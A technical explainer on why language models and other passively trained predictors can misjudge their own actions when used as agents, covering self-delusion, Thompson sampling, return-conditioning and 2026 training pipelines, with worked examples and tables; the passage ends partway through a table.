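# Limits of passively trained predictors when they are used as agents

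## What it means to turn a predictor into an agent

A passively trained predictor is a model that has learned from records of what other people or programs did. It assigns probabilities to the next item in such a record. Large language models start out this way, trained on text to predict the next word or part of a word. An agent takes actions that change what it observes next. Turning a predictor into an agent takes little engineering, since a program can carry out the actions that the model predicts. Machine-learning researchers disagree about how well the resulting agent can learn to use an *interactive resource*, which is anything that responds to actions, such as a slot-machine arm, a search engine or a code interpreter. Some of them expect such an agent to mistake its own actions for evidence about the world.

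*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is an early and well-documented case. Researchers at OpenAI built a text-only browser on top of the Bing search engine so that the language model GPT-3 could answer questions by looking things up. They recorded about 6,000 sessions of people using the browser, mostly to answer questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. At each step, the person saw the question and part of a web page, and issued one command: run a search, follow a link, find a phrase, quote a passage, scroll, go back, or stop and write the answer. The researchers trained GPT-3 to predict that command from a written summary of the same screen. They then connected the model to the browser, so its commands went to Bing and the page that came back went into the next summary.

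The 6,000 sessions are *passive data*, also called logged data, which record actions and outcomes that others produced and the learner could not influence. *Behaviour cloning* trains a model to predict demonstrators' recorded actions by adjusting it to give those actions as high a probability as possible. This produces a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

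Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, a paper from DeepMind, describe the conversion in general form. Write a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on for a sequence of actions and the observations that follow them. A predictor fitted to such sequences supplies

P(next action | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ),

the probability of each possible next action given everything so far. To forecast a demonstrator, one reads off these probabilities and waits to see what the demonstrator does. To act, one draws an action at random according to the same probabilities, carries it out, adds the action and the response to the sequence, and repeats. The model and the formula are the same in both uses. But in the first use every a in the sequence came from the demonstrator, and in the second the a's came from the model.

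The conversion changes the situations the model encounters. If it follows a link that no demonstrator would have followed, it lands on a page unlike any in the records and has less relevant data for its next prediction. Researchers call learning *on-policy* when the learner's own actions produced the situations it learns from, and *off-policy* when someone else's did. Behaviour cloning is entirely off-policy. The conversion also changes what can be inferred from the earlier actions, and it would do so even if every page were familiar.

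### Seeing an action and setting it

People who use a search engine know things that a log of their commands doesn't contain. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) describes this gap for today's web agents, which observe only the current page, while people draw on implicit knowledge of where to begin, how to refine a search and how to tell when the job is done. A fact that influenced the demonstrator's actions but is missing from what the model sees is *hidden context*. If it also affects the outcome, it is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes action and outcome correlate beyond the action's own effect. For example, experts' searches may succeed so often partly because experts already know part of the answer.

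Suppose a question has two plausible answers, A and B, each correct half the time. Demonstrators have a good idea beforehand of which is correct, so they search for the correct one nine times out of ten. Anyone who sees a search for A in the log can infer that A is correct with probability 90%, because the demonstrator's choice is evidence of what the demonstrator knew.

Now suppose the model acts. It has no information about which answer is correct, so it assigns each search a probability of 50%, and it happens to sample "search for A". This sample did not depend on which answer is correct, so the probability that A is correct is still 50%. Causal theorists call this an *intervention* and write it do(a). In an intervention, something sets the action from outside, so the action carries no information about the causes that usually produce it.

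Suppose the results page favours B, and that such pages favour the correct answer only 60% of the time. An agent that treated its search as a coin flip would lower the probability of A from 50% to 40%. An agent that treated its search as a demonstrator's would count having searched for A as evidence for A, so it would start from 90% and drop only to about 86%. If demonstrators choose every query by the same nine-in-ten rule, the first agent searches for A again with probability 42%, and the second with probability 79%.

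The string "search for A" is the same whether a demonstrator or the predictor typed it, so the transcript doesn't show the difference. A predictor trained only on demonstrators' searches learns the 90% reading, which is correct for its training data. Ortega and colleagues use the term *self-delusion* for the error that results when the predictor applies that reading to its own searches. They reduce the problem to a choice between two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog.

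How much harm it does depends on the resource. If the results page in the example favoured the correct answer 99% of the time, the two agents would give A probabilities of 1% and about 8%, and both would almost certainly move on to B. Ortega and colleagues accept the general point, and expect the effect to be negligible where observations carry enough information about the hidden context. The effect is therefore much less harmful with a code interpreter that prints an error message than with a slot machine that pays out at random.

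### Two questions that are easy to run together

Arguments about whether predictors can use tools often mix two questions. The strategy question is whether passive data can teach a strategy for using a resource. The updating question is whether the model updates correctly on what it has just done.

A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Nakano and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could not have operated their browser before it saw demonstrations, because it did not know the command format. Sound reasoning about its own actions would not have helped. It learned the format from the recorded sessions, along with habits such as quoting a passage before moving on. A cloned model can pick up such habits and still read too much into its own first query, as in the example above.

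The two papers most often used to represent opposite sides of the dispute focus on different questions. Ortega and colleagues mainly study updating, while Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, mainly study strategy. The 2023 paper reports that agents trained to imitate records of an expert's experiments went on to run useful experiments on systems that were new to them. It describes these results as complementing those of Ortega and colleagues, and does not deny that confounding is a problem for passive learners.

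Lampinen and colleagues also point out that passive data need not be purely observational. A scientific paper reports what happened when somebody changed something, and its data are still interventional for a reader who didn't run the experiment. The web contains a lot of such material, including accounts of people debugging programs, so a model can learn about interventions passively. But these are other people's interventions, and the updating question concerns the model's own.

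Success at a task does not by itself settle the updating question. Human judges preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, which shows that the model could use a search engine competently but not how it weighed its own queries. That model was also not produced by cloning alone. The researchers collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. Generating 64 answers with the cloned model and keeping the one the second model ranked highest beat the cloned model alone in 68% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning, in which the model browsed, received a score and adjusted its policy, beat the cloned model alone in 58%.

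### How developers train language agents in 2026

Developers still follow the same outline, training a model first to predict text, then on demonstrations, and then through practice with feedback. The practice stage is now much larger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) documents each stage for one example, Reflection's open-weight model Beam.

Beam began with pretraining, which meant predicting the next token (a word or word fragment) over 23.8 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific text. Midtraining followed, on about 950 billion more tokens chosen to strengthen reasoning, programming and the use of a terminal. Both stages are passive. Next came a short round of supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning. The demonstrator was an earlier version of Reflection's own model, whose attempts at tasks the team filtered for correctness and quality. This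 round was meant only to set the format of answers and tool calls and to teach some habits of reasoning.

The model then began to act, making more than 100 million attempts at tasks from a pool of nearly one million over four weeks of reinforcement learning. For web search, each task paired a question with a reference answer. The model could query a live search provider and open the pages it found, and it earned a reward if its final answer matched the reference. The learning was nearly, but not exactly, on-policy, because attempts ran while training continued and their tokens came from a policy that was on average five updates old. In this stage the actions in the model's context are its own and the responses to them are real, so an agent that relies too much on its own guesses will tend to lose reward.

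Reflection finished with *on-policy distillation*. A student model generated its own attempts, and specialised teacher models supplied their probabilities for the next token at each point the student reached. The team used no other reward at this stage. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a much smaller model for personal devices, lists the same technique alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

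The Beam run offers some evidence on how far practice with one resource carries over to another. The tasks in the first 83% of reinforcement learning included no searching or browsing, yet during that period the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9. The team took the first measurement 27% of the way through the run, so the starting score shouldn't be credited to passive data alone.

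Training for agent work also starts earlier than it used to. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that pretraining text contains almost no records of agents at work, and that developers now add such records in midtraining. In their experiments at NVIDIA, midtraining on natural software data alone raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming repairs, from 59.7 to 60.5 after identical fine-tuning. Including a small share of agent records in the mixture raised it to 63.5. Each figure comes from a single training run, and they warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of fully open models, describes a similar pipeline. Agent records are added well before the final stages, and the largest model also has a separate search specialist trained with reinforcement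 learning.

Singhal and colleagues also tested which parts of these records a model should learn to predict. After fine-tuning, the model scored 37.8 when trained on the agent's turns alone and 27.5 when trained on the tool's responses as well. They suggest that learning to predict long, noisy outputs such as test logs takes capacity away from learning to act. Training on the agent's turns alone is behaviour cloning in the strict sense, but it does not resolve the updating question, because the model still reads the recorded actions as context and someone else took those actions.

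Closed laboratories publish less about their methods. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning. The leading agents of 2026 are therefore poor tests of what passive data can do on its own. Better evidence comes from models whose training stopped after the passive stages, and from small experiments in which the researcher controls what the demonstrator knows.

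### Four views

Ortega and colleagues hold that if demonstrators acted on knowledge missing from the records, no quantity of records will in general teach a model to treat its own actions correctly without assumptions about what is missing. Lampinen and colleagues hold that a model can learn from passive data to experiment and to use what it finds, provided that the records include experiments and the model can act after training. Many researchers in offline reinforcement learning, the study of learning from logs that include rewards, hold that recorded rewards can make passive data sufficient for training an agent, because the learner can estimate which actions worked well instead of merely copying what people did. Others hold that some interaction is needed, whether the learner practises on the resource itself or a teacher responds to what the learner does.

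## The view that predictors mistake their own actions for evidence

Ortega and colleagues concluded that sampling actions from a model of an expert's records does not in general produce an adaptive agent, although it works under certain assumptions. Their argument applies even to a model that predicts the expert perfectly, because it concerns what the model infers from actions it chose itself.

### Two boxes, one prize

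One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model then learns from records that list only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

Write θ for the hidden context, which here is the number of the box with the prize, and a for the box that someone opens. Half the records read "box 1, prize" and half read "box 2, prize". A model that fits them perfectly can't tell which box the expert will open next, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. Once it sees the expert's choice, it predicts the prize with certainty:

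P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

The sum runs over the two arrangements and weights each by P(θ | a), its probability given the expert's choice. An expert who opens box 1 must know the prize is there, so that arrangement gets all the weight. This is the right prediction for anyone watching the expert.

Now the model has to open a box, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It samples from its own even prediction and gets, say, box 1. The record of this episode begins with "box 1", just as it would if the expert had chosen, so the model again predicts the prize with certainty. It would have been equally certain after sampling box 2. The true probability is:

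P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

Here each arrangement keeps its original probability P(θ), because the model picked a box without any information about θ.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, a 2024 paper, gives a stock-market version of the example. An expert trader makes money by using intuition or private data. A model that imitates the trades has neither, so it is as likely to lose money as to make it, yet it predicts a profit whatever it buys.

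The box example is too extreme to show what happens after the model opens a box and finds a frog. The records contain no frogs, so updating on one by Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. Showing how the error affects later choices requires an example in which the expert is sometimes wrong.

### The factor that separates the two beliefs

After an observation o, the model can update its belief about the hidden context, meaning the probability it gives to each θ. Ortega and colleagues compare two versions of this update. The first, which they call conditioning, treats the action as something the model observed. The second treats it as an intervention.

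P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the demonstrator would take action a if θ were true. This factor belongs in the calculation when an informed demonstrator acted, but it should be left out when the model acted without access to θ, because the model's choice was then equally likely under every θ. Both formulas keep P(o | θ, a), so the model still learns from the results of its action.

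The same factor drops out in an example from *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), in which a farmer switches on a lawn sprinkler whose running time normally depends on the season. Once the farmer does this, the season no longer determines whether the sprinkler is on, so the term linking the two disappears. The other terms stay because the sprinkler still makes the pavement just as slippery.

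Engineers who design controllers rarely have to consider this problem. Their models usually describe only the environment and treat the action as an input the controller chooses, so there is no P(a | θ) to remove. The problem arises when one model predicts both actions and observations, as a language model does.

Ortega had worked on the problem for more than a decade, first with Daniel Braun at the University of Cambridge. Their paper *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) describes a statistician who fits a model to the first value in a series and uses the model to simulate the second. She would not add the simulated value to her data, because it only reflects what her model already contains. Then she learns that the source will produce the third value in response to her simulated one. She now has to take the simulated value into account as a condition under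 which the third value arose, but still not as evidence about the source.

*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) applies this to an agent that combines several specialists, each designed for a different environment. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it gives each specialist a weight and picks one at random according to the weights. Under ordinary conditioning, specialists that favour an action gain weight merely because the agent chose it. Ortega and Braun's rule changes the weights only when the environment responds.

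### Five arms and a fallible expert

The 2021 paper tests the two updates on a slot machine with five arms, each equally likely to be the best one. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and every other arm with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model has all these probabilities but isn't told which arm is best.

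Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to arm 3 being the best, then pulls it and gets nothing. A conditioning model treats the pull itself as evidence. An expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best as if another arm is, so the pull raises the probability to 60%. A failure has probability 0.25 on the best arm and 0.75 on any other, so the failure then divides the odds that arm 3 is the best by three. This lowers the probability to 33%, still above the initial 20%. An intervening model updates only on the failure, and its probability drops from 20% to about 8%.

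The table shows both models after further failures on the same arm. The expert pulls that arm 60% of the time if it is the best and 10% of the time if it isn't. Each model's chance of pulling it again is the average of these two rates, weighted by the model's belief that the arm is the best.

| Failures so far | Belief that this arm is best, conditioning | Chance of pulling it next, conditioning | Belief that this arm is best, intervening | Chance of pulling it next, intervening |
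|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 27% | 8% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% | 3% | 11% |
| 3 | 67% | 43% | 1% | 10% |

Whenever the conditioning model pulls an arm, its belief in that arm rises, whatever the result. A payout multiplies the odds by eighteen, and a failure multiplies them by two. The belief falls only when the model pulls a different arm. These updates would be sensible for a person watching the expert, who knows the answer, because the expert's choice of an arm is stronger evidence for it than one failure is against it. The model wrongly treats its own choices as equally strong evidence.

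Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each model, and arm 1 is the best arm in every run. In one run, the conditioning model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and arm 4 once. It collected five payouts and never tried arm 1. In another, it settled on arm 2, pulling it fourteen times and arm 1 once, and it kept mostly to arm 2 while its last five pulls failed. In the remaining run, it alternated between arms 2 and 1 for five pulls and then stayed with arm 1, which happened to be the best arm.

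The intervening model switched between arms more often at first. In one run it didn't choose arm 1 until the eleventh pull. In the last ten pulls of every run, it chose arm 1 eight or nine times.

Six short runs are too few to estimate how often each model goes wrong, but the probabilities explain the pattern. If the machine gave no feedback, a conditioning model's pulls would look exactly like those of an expert whose best arm had been drawn at random. The model would become more and more certain of an answer that came from its own early samples. Feedback makes the model more likely to settle on the right arm but doesn't guarantee it. A model that has become certain of a wrong arm wins on only 30% of its pulls, compared with 35% for pulling arms at random and 55% for the expert.

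### Why the corrected agent amounts to Thompson sampling

An agent that treats its past actions as interventions chooses its next action from this distribution:

P(next action | do(past actions), observations) = Σ_θ P(next action | θ) P(θ | do(past actions), observations)

The agent can sample from such a sum simply by drawing one hypothesis θ according to its current belief and then doing what the expert would do if θ were true. After one failure on arm 3, for example, it draws "arm 3 is best" with probability 8% and each of the alternatives with probability 23%, then imitates the expert for the arm it has drawn.

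This procedure is *Thompson sampling*, which dates from a 1933 paper on drug trials. Thompson wanted to find the better of two drugs while giving as few patients as possible the worse one, according to Ortega and Braun's (2013) *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*. He proposed giving each drug to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it was the better one. A drug that looked worse through bad luck would still go to some patients, so its estimate could recover. Researchers had generally treated the method as a useful rule of thumb, but Ortega and Braun derive it from probability theory plus the rule that past actions are interventions. In their explanation, an agent can be surprised by what it observes but not by what it has chosen to do.

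The conditioning model also acts as if it drew a hypothesis and imitated the matching expert, but it draws from a belief inflated by its own earlier actions. In this theory, an agent that doesn't count its own actions as evidence keeps trying different arms for as long as the evidence leaves the best arm uncertain, so exploration needs no separate mechanism.

Ortega and Braun's 2008 paper proves that the corrected agent's behaviour approaches that of the right expert under two conditions. First, the evidence against a wrong hypothesis must not vary without limit from run to run. Second, hypotheses that no observation can separate while the agent follows the right policy must recommend the same actions, or else the agent could waver between them forever. The paper also reports a simulation on machines with ten arms, averaged over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. It compared the corrected agent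 with Gittins indices, an established solution to the bandit problem that took several hours to compute in advance. The Gittins method did much better early on, but the corrected agent eventually matched it. A simpler strategy that mostly pulled the arm with the best record so far got stuck and pulled the best arm only about 60% of the time.

Removing the delusion doesn't make an agent explore well in every setting, as Ortega and Braun themselves show with a counterexample. In one environment, the agent gets a reward only after taking action A k times in a row, and any B sends it back to the start. In a second environment, A and B swap roles. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. An optimal planner tries A k times and, if no reward comes, switches to B. The corrected agent has no evidence favouring either hypothesis, so it samples a new one at every step and is equally likely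 to choose A or B each time. It needs about 2ᵏ steps to produce a run of k identical actions by chance, which is about a million for k = 20. Keeping the same hypothesis for several steps can help, but Ortega and Braun show that this can also fail when the environment changes over time.

### Why more records or a larger model leave the error in place

Ortega and colleagues argue that more training and larger models will not remove the delusion, because the fault is in what the model learns to predict. Training moves the model closer to the probabilities in the records, which already reflect what the expert knew.

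In a variant of the box game, the player picks a box first, and a host then puts the prize in that box. Half the records again read "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize", but a player who opens a box at random now wins every time, so P(prize | do(a)) is 1 rather than 1/2. The two games produce identical records but require different predictions, and no quantity of such records could show which game produced them. A predictor would also need to know whether the prize's location influenced the choice or the choice influenced the location. Ortega and colleagues show in equations that reversing the order of cause and effect changes the result of the intervention.

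The records can't substitute for the world when training the model on its own actions. Suppose the expert in one record opened box 2 and found the prize, but the model chooses box 1. The record doesn't show what would have happened. A trainer could switch to a record that begins with box 1, but in every such record the prize was in box 1. Switching therefore puts the prize in whichever box the model chose, which reproduces the delusion. Ortega and colleagues note that this would happen even if the records contained every possible sequence of actions and observations.

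Self-delusion is distinct from covariate shift, the difference between the situations a model meets in training and those it meets in use. If covariate shift is the only problem, an imitator that predicts the expert's choices exactly gains nothing from extra training on its own mistakes. With hidden context, the imitator stays biased however accurate its predictions become. The proposed remedy, counterfactual teaching, needs an expert who knows θ and can respond while the model acts. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still describes the problem in these terms, and notes that earlier methods of this kind need an interactive demonstrator, a simulator or both.

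The argument applies only to records that leave out what the expert knew. Logs that also included uninformed players would include some who found frogs, and text that explained the rules of the game would supply the causal order. The two-box example can't show whether real training data contain enough of such material, which is an empirical question.

Filtering can also produce the misleading records without any expert. If a player opens boxes at random and somebody deletes the losses, only "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize" remain. Developers who keep only successful demonstrations, as Reflection did when it filtered Beam's for correctness, run a similar risk. Lucky guesses look like knowledge in the data that remains, because the filter has removed equally reasonable guesses that failed.

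### When the actions are words

For a language model, writing a word is an action and reading a user's word is an observation. The hidden context θ is whatever the human authors of the training text knew, felt or intended but didn't write down. Ortega and colleagues consider a sequence in which a user supplies the words x₁ and x₃ and the model writes x₂ in between. Before predicting the fourth word, the model should update its belief about θ as follows:

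P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ)

Ordinary prediction multiplies by one more factor, P(x₂ | θ, x₁), so it treats the model's own word x₂ as evidence of what a human author knew. The user's reply x₃ still counts fully as evidence, including as a reply to x₂.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* gives an example in which a model wrongly writes that a text is by Maxwell. At the next step, that attribution is part of the model's context. Much of the training text came from people who had information the model lacks, so the model has reason to treat the attribution as evidence, even though it is only the model's own guess.

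Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined chat in which a restaurant's assistant tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos, not cheeseburgers, and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it answers "cheeseburgers." Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the assistant treating its own earlier sentences as ordinary evidence. Because the dialogue is invented, it illustrates their explanation but gives no evidence about how often real systems do this.

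To avoid the error, a model would have to treat a word it wrote and the same word from a user as two different symbols. This enlarges the learning problem. Three words with two possible values each can form 8 histories, but 64 if each word can also come from either the user or the model. Chat formats label whose turn it is, but that isn't enough to prevent the error. If well-informed people wrote the example answers that carry the assistant's label, a model trained to predict them still learns that text with this label reflects what those people knew.

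Ortega and colleagues also warn about model-written text that ends up in a later training set. A model that learns from such text as though people had written it will tend to confirm its earlier biases.

### Where the argument applies

The delusion occurs only when some of the context is hidden from the model. If somebody writes the prize's location on the lid of each box, the model knows θ before it acts. The factor P(a | θ) then adds no information about θ, and conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. Rich observations have nearly the same effect, and Ortega and colleagues expect trouble mainly where observations are vague and the agent can't gather better ones. They don't measure how common such cases are. They ran their bandit simulations on a model whose probabilities they specified, and they report no test on a trained network.

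Evidence that hidden causes damage imitation in other ways doesn't fill that gap. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained a simulated ant-like robot to cross a maze from an expert's demonstrations. A wind that the imitator couldn't sense affected both its compass reading and the course of the demonstrations. Standard imitators learned to turn according to the compass, and almost never reached the goal once the wind changed. Two new methods that ignored the compass and could practise in the simulator averaged 90% of the expert's success rate across the tasks. But the standard imitators misread an instrument rather than their own earlier actions, and Ortega and colleagues explicitly treat that kind of error as a separate problem.

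The long-run harm from conditioning also depends on the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant of AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that considers every computable environment and favours the simple ones. The variant uses one predictor for both its actions and its observations, so each action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it. They prove that certain sequences of actions prevent this predictor from ever becoming reliably certain about an environment that just repeats each action back. But when they rescale its probabilities to add up to one, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness. These results fit the contrast between a code interpreter, which usually returns the same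 output for the same input, and a slot machine. However, the results are about prediction and don't show that the agent would choose its actions well.

A different objection is that an agent's own action can be real evidence. The do(a) formula assumes that the agent's choice is independent of the hidden context, as it is when a model samples a box at random. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which shares a co-author, Marcus Hutter, with the 2021 paper, considers environments that contain other agents similar to the one acting. If two copies of the same program face the same decision, each copy's choice is good evidence about what the other will do, even though neither choice causes the other. An agent that discards this evidence will predict its copy worse.

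Meulemans and colleagues apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They argue that an agent playing against an exact copy of itself should treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate. This gives no reason to bring P(a | θ) back for a slot machine or a code interpreter, because nothing inside them shares the agent's policy. The assumption that nothing in the environment shares that policy is less secure when a language model hands part of a task to another instance of itself.

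## The view that a predictor asked for success plans for the wrong agent

Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrators' mistakes along with their skill. To get a better agent from the same records, a developer can use *return-conditioning*, which means asking the predictor which action would appear in a record that ends with a stated total reward, or return. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues argue in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that the answer can mislead an agent even if the records leave out nothing about the environment. The demonstrators vary in skill, and the predictor answers as if demonstrators like these will choose the remaining actions.

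### Asking for a score

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) made return-conditioning popular. The method turns each record into a sequence that lists, for every step, the reward still to come, the situation and the action. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, learns to predict each action from everything before it. To use the model, a person enters a target return and the starting situation. A program carries out the predicted action, lowers the target by any reward received, and has the model predict the next action.

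In one demonstration, the model learned from random walks through a network of points, with a penalty of 1 for each step before the goal. When asked for the highest possible return at every point, it produced shortest paths, although no walk in the records was an attempt to find one. Trained on recordings of three simulated walking robots, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Plain behaviour cloning averaged 46.4, and conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, averaged 63.9.

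Copying only the better records can achieve as much. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, kept the top 10% of the robot records and trained a simpler network to imitate them. On versions of the tasks that give the whole reward at the end, this network scored 78.2 on average, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and took about a third of the time to train. They reason that when the reward only separates success from failure, the target return only serves to identify the good records. In that case, asking for success and copying the successes produce much the same policy, and the criticism by Douglas and colleagues applies to both.

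### Three cards

Douglas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Every other sequence loses.

Suppose all the recorded players chose at random. Those who started with a diamond won only a quarter of the time, because they needed two more diamonds. Those who started with a heart won half the time. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is:

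P(diamond | reward) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

An agent that samples its first card from this prediction will start with a heart two times out of three. The prediction is correct for random players but misleading for the agent. If the agent started with a diamond, the same predictor, still asked for a reward, would choose diamonds in both remaining rounds, since every winning record that starts with a diamond continues that way. The agent would then win every time, but the calculation uses the random players' 25% chance of winning after a diamond.

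Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. The agent chooses its action as if a weaker player from the training data would make the later moves. This also happens when a few experts and many weak players use the same opening. The opening is then mostly evidence that the player is weak, so a predictor asked for success tends to avoid it. The confounder here is the player's identity, whereas in self-delusion it is a hidden fact about the environment.

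Incoherence explains only part of the agent's poor start. Even if the calculation used the agent's own certain win after a diamond, the agent would choose a diamond with probability only 2/3. This is because conditioning on success weights each action by how often it succeeds, and hearts succeed half the time.

The example also depends on chance. If a heart start gave a guaranteed half point instead, asking for a full point would produce a diamond every time. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. In an environment without randomness, a predictor asked for the best achievable return will get it if the records include that return and the model fits them perfectly.

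The records may not include a total high enough to steer the agent towards the better choice, as another example shows. A player's first move leads to one of two branches. In the better branch, a good move earns 1 point, but the recorded players make it only 10% of the time. In the worse branch, a good move earns half a point, and they make it 50% of the time. Earning 3 points takes three good moves in the better branch, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or six in the worse branch, with a probability of 1 in 64. Asking for 3 points therefore steers the agent into the worse branch. Only asking for a total that the worse branch can't produce steers the agent into the better one, and in a game of 20 steps, at most one record in ten billion reaches such a total.

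In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reset the target at each step to the highest return that any record achieved from the current situation. The random-walk demonstration used the same idea. An agent can then combine a good start from one record with a good ending from another, which it can't do while following a target taken from a single record. But where chance affects the outcome, the highest recorded return may have been due to luck.

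### Retraining on the agent's own successes

Douglas and colleagues propose letting the agent play, retraining the predictor on the games it won, and then asking for success again. If π is the current policy, the next one is:

G(π)(a | s) = P_π(a | s, reward)

This is the probability that π took action a in situation s, given that it went on to win. By Bayes' rule, each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success under the current policy and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After the first round of the card game, a diamond start always wins and a heart start wins half the time. Each later round therefore doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

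| Rounds of conditioning on success | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first round makes the opening worse but still raises the chance of winning from 3/8 to 2/3, because it corrects the second and third moves.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure leads to an optimal policy under certain assumptions. The game must have a fixed number of steps and finitely many situations and actions. The reward must be all or nothing and come only at the end. The starting policy must give every action some probability in every situation. The proof also assumes that in each round the agent plays unlimited games and the model fits them perfectly.

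Their proof describes the final policy in terms of the best fixed sequences of actions, which doesn't suit games where the best move depends on earlier chance events. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves a broader result that covers random environments and rewards that can arrive at any step. The procedure converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes, so no number of rounds will introduce an action the starting policy never takes. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already proved convergence for an older algorithm that, according to Brun and Sun, makes the same update.

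Repeated conditioning on success can converge very slowly. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that an exact round of conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, but shows that it may hardly raise it. In one example, a slot machine has two arms that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the records come from players who pulled each arm equally often. One round raises the better arm's share of pulls from 50% to only 50.5%, and the share takes about 230 rounds to reach 99%. Someone who compared the two payout rates would need plenty of data, but could then switch to the better arm at once.

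### A padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues also trained small transformers on two games. In the first, which tests self-delusion, a padlock opens when its 15 switches all match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code never change, but the last five are random in each game. The experts in the recorded games know the whole code and flip only the switches that are wrong. The model receives the starting positions and the flips, so it can learn the first ten digits but not the last five.

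In the records, the lock always opens once the expert has finished with the last five switches. If a model predicts the same after its own guesses, that prediction is a delusion. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability that the lock had just opened and the true probability. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. It was 1.386, the value for a model that is certain of an event with a true probability of one in four. After they retrained the model on its own attempts, labelling those that failed as failures, the divergence fell to 0.177.

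After retraining, the model's success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, and the researchers give no margin of error. An agent that set the ten known switches and then flipped each of the other five once would try 6 of the 32 possible combinations, so it would succeed about 19% of the time. Both versions of the model did slightly worse. Retraining greatly improved the model's predictions about its own guesses, but apparently didn't make it keep searching. The expert records still helped, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock 0.05% of the time.

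The second experiment tests incoherence. The researchers trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, asked it for a win and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They then retrained it twice, each time on 10,000 of its own games in which it moved first. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and the results are averages over four repetitions.

| | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
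|---|---|---|---|
| Score moving first, asked for victory | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Score moving second, asked for victory | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Score moving first, not asked for victory | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Divergence when moving first | 4.48 | 4.05 | 4.63 |

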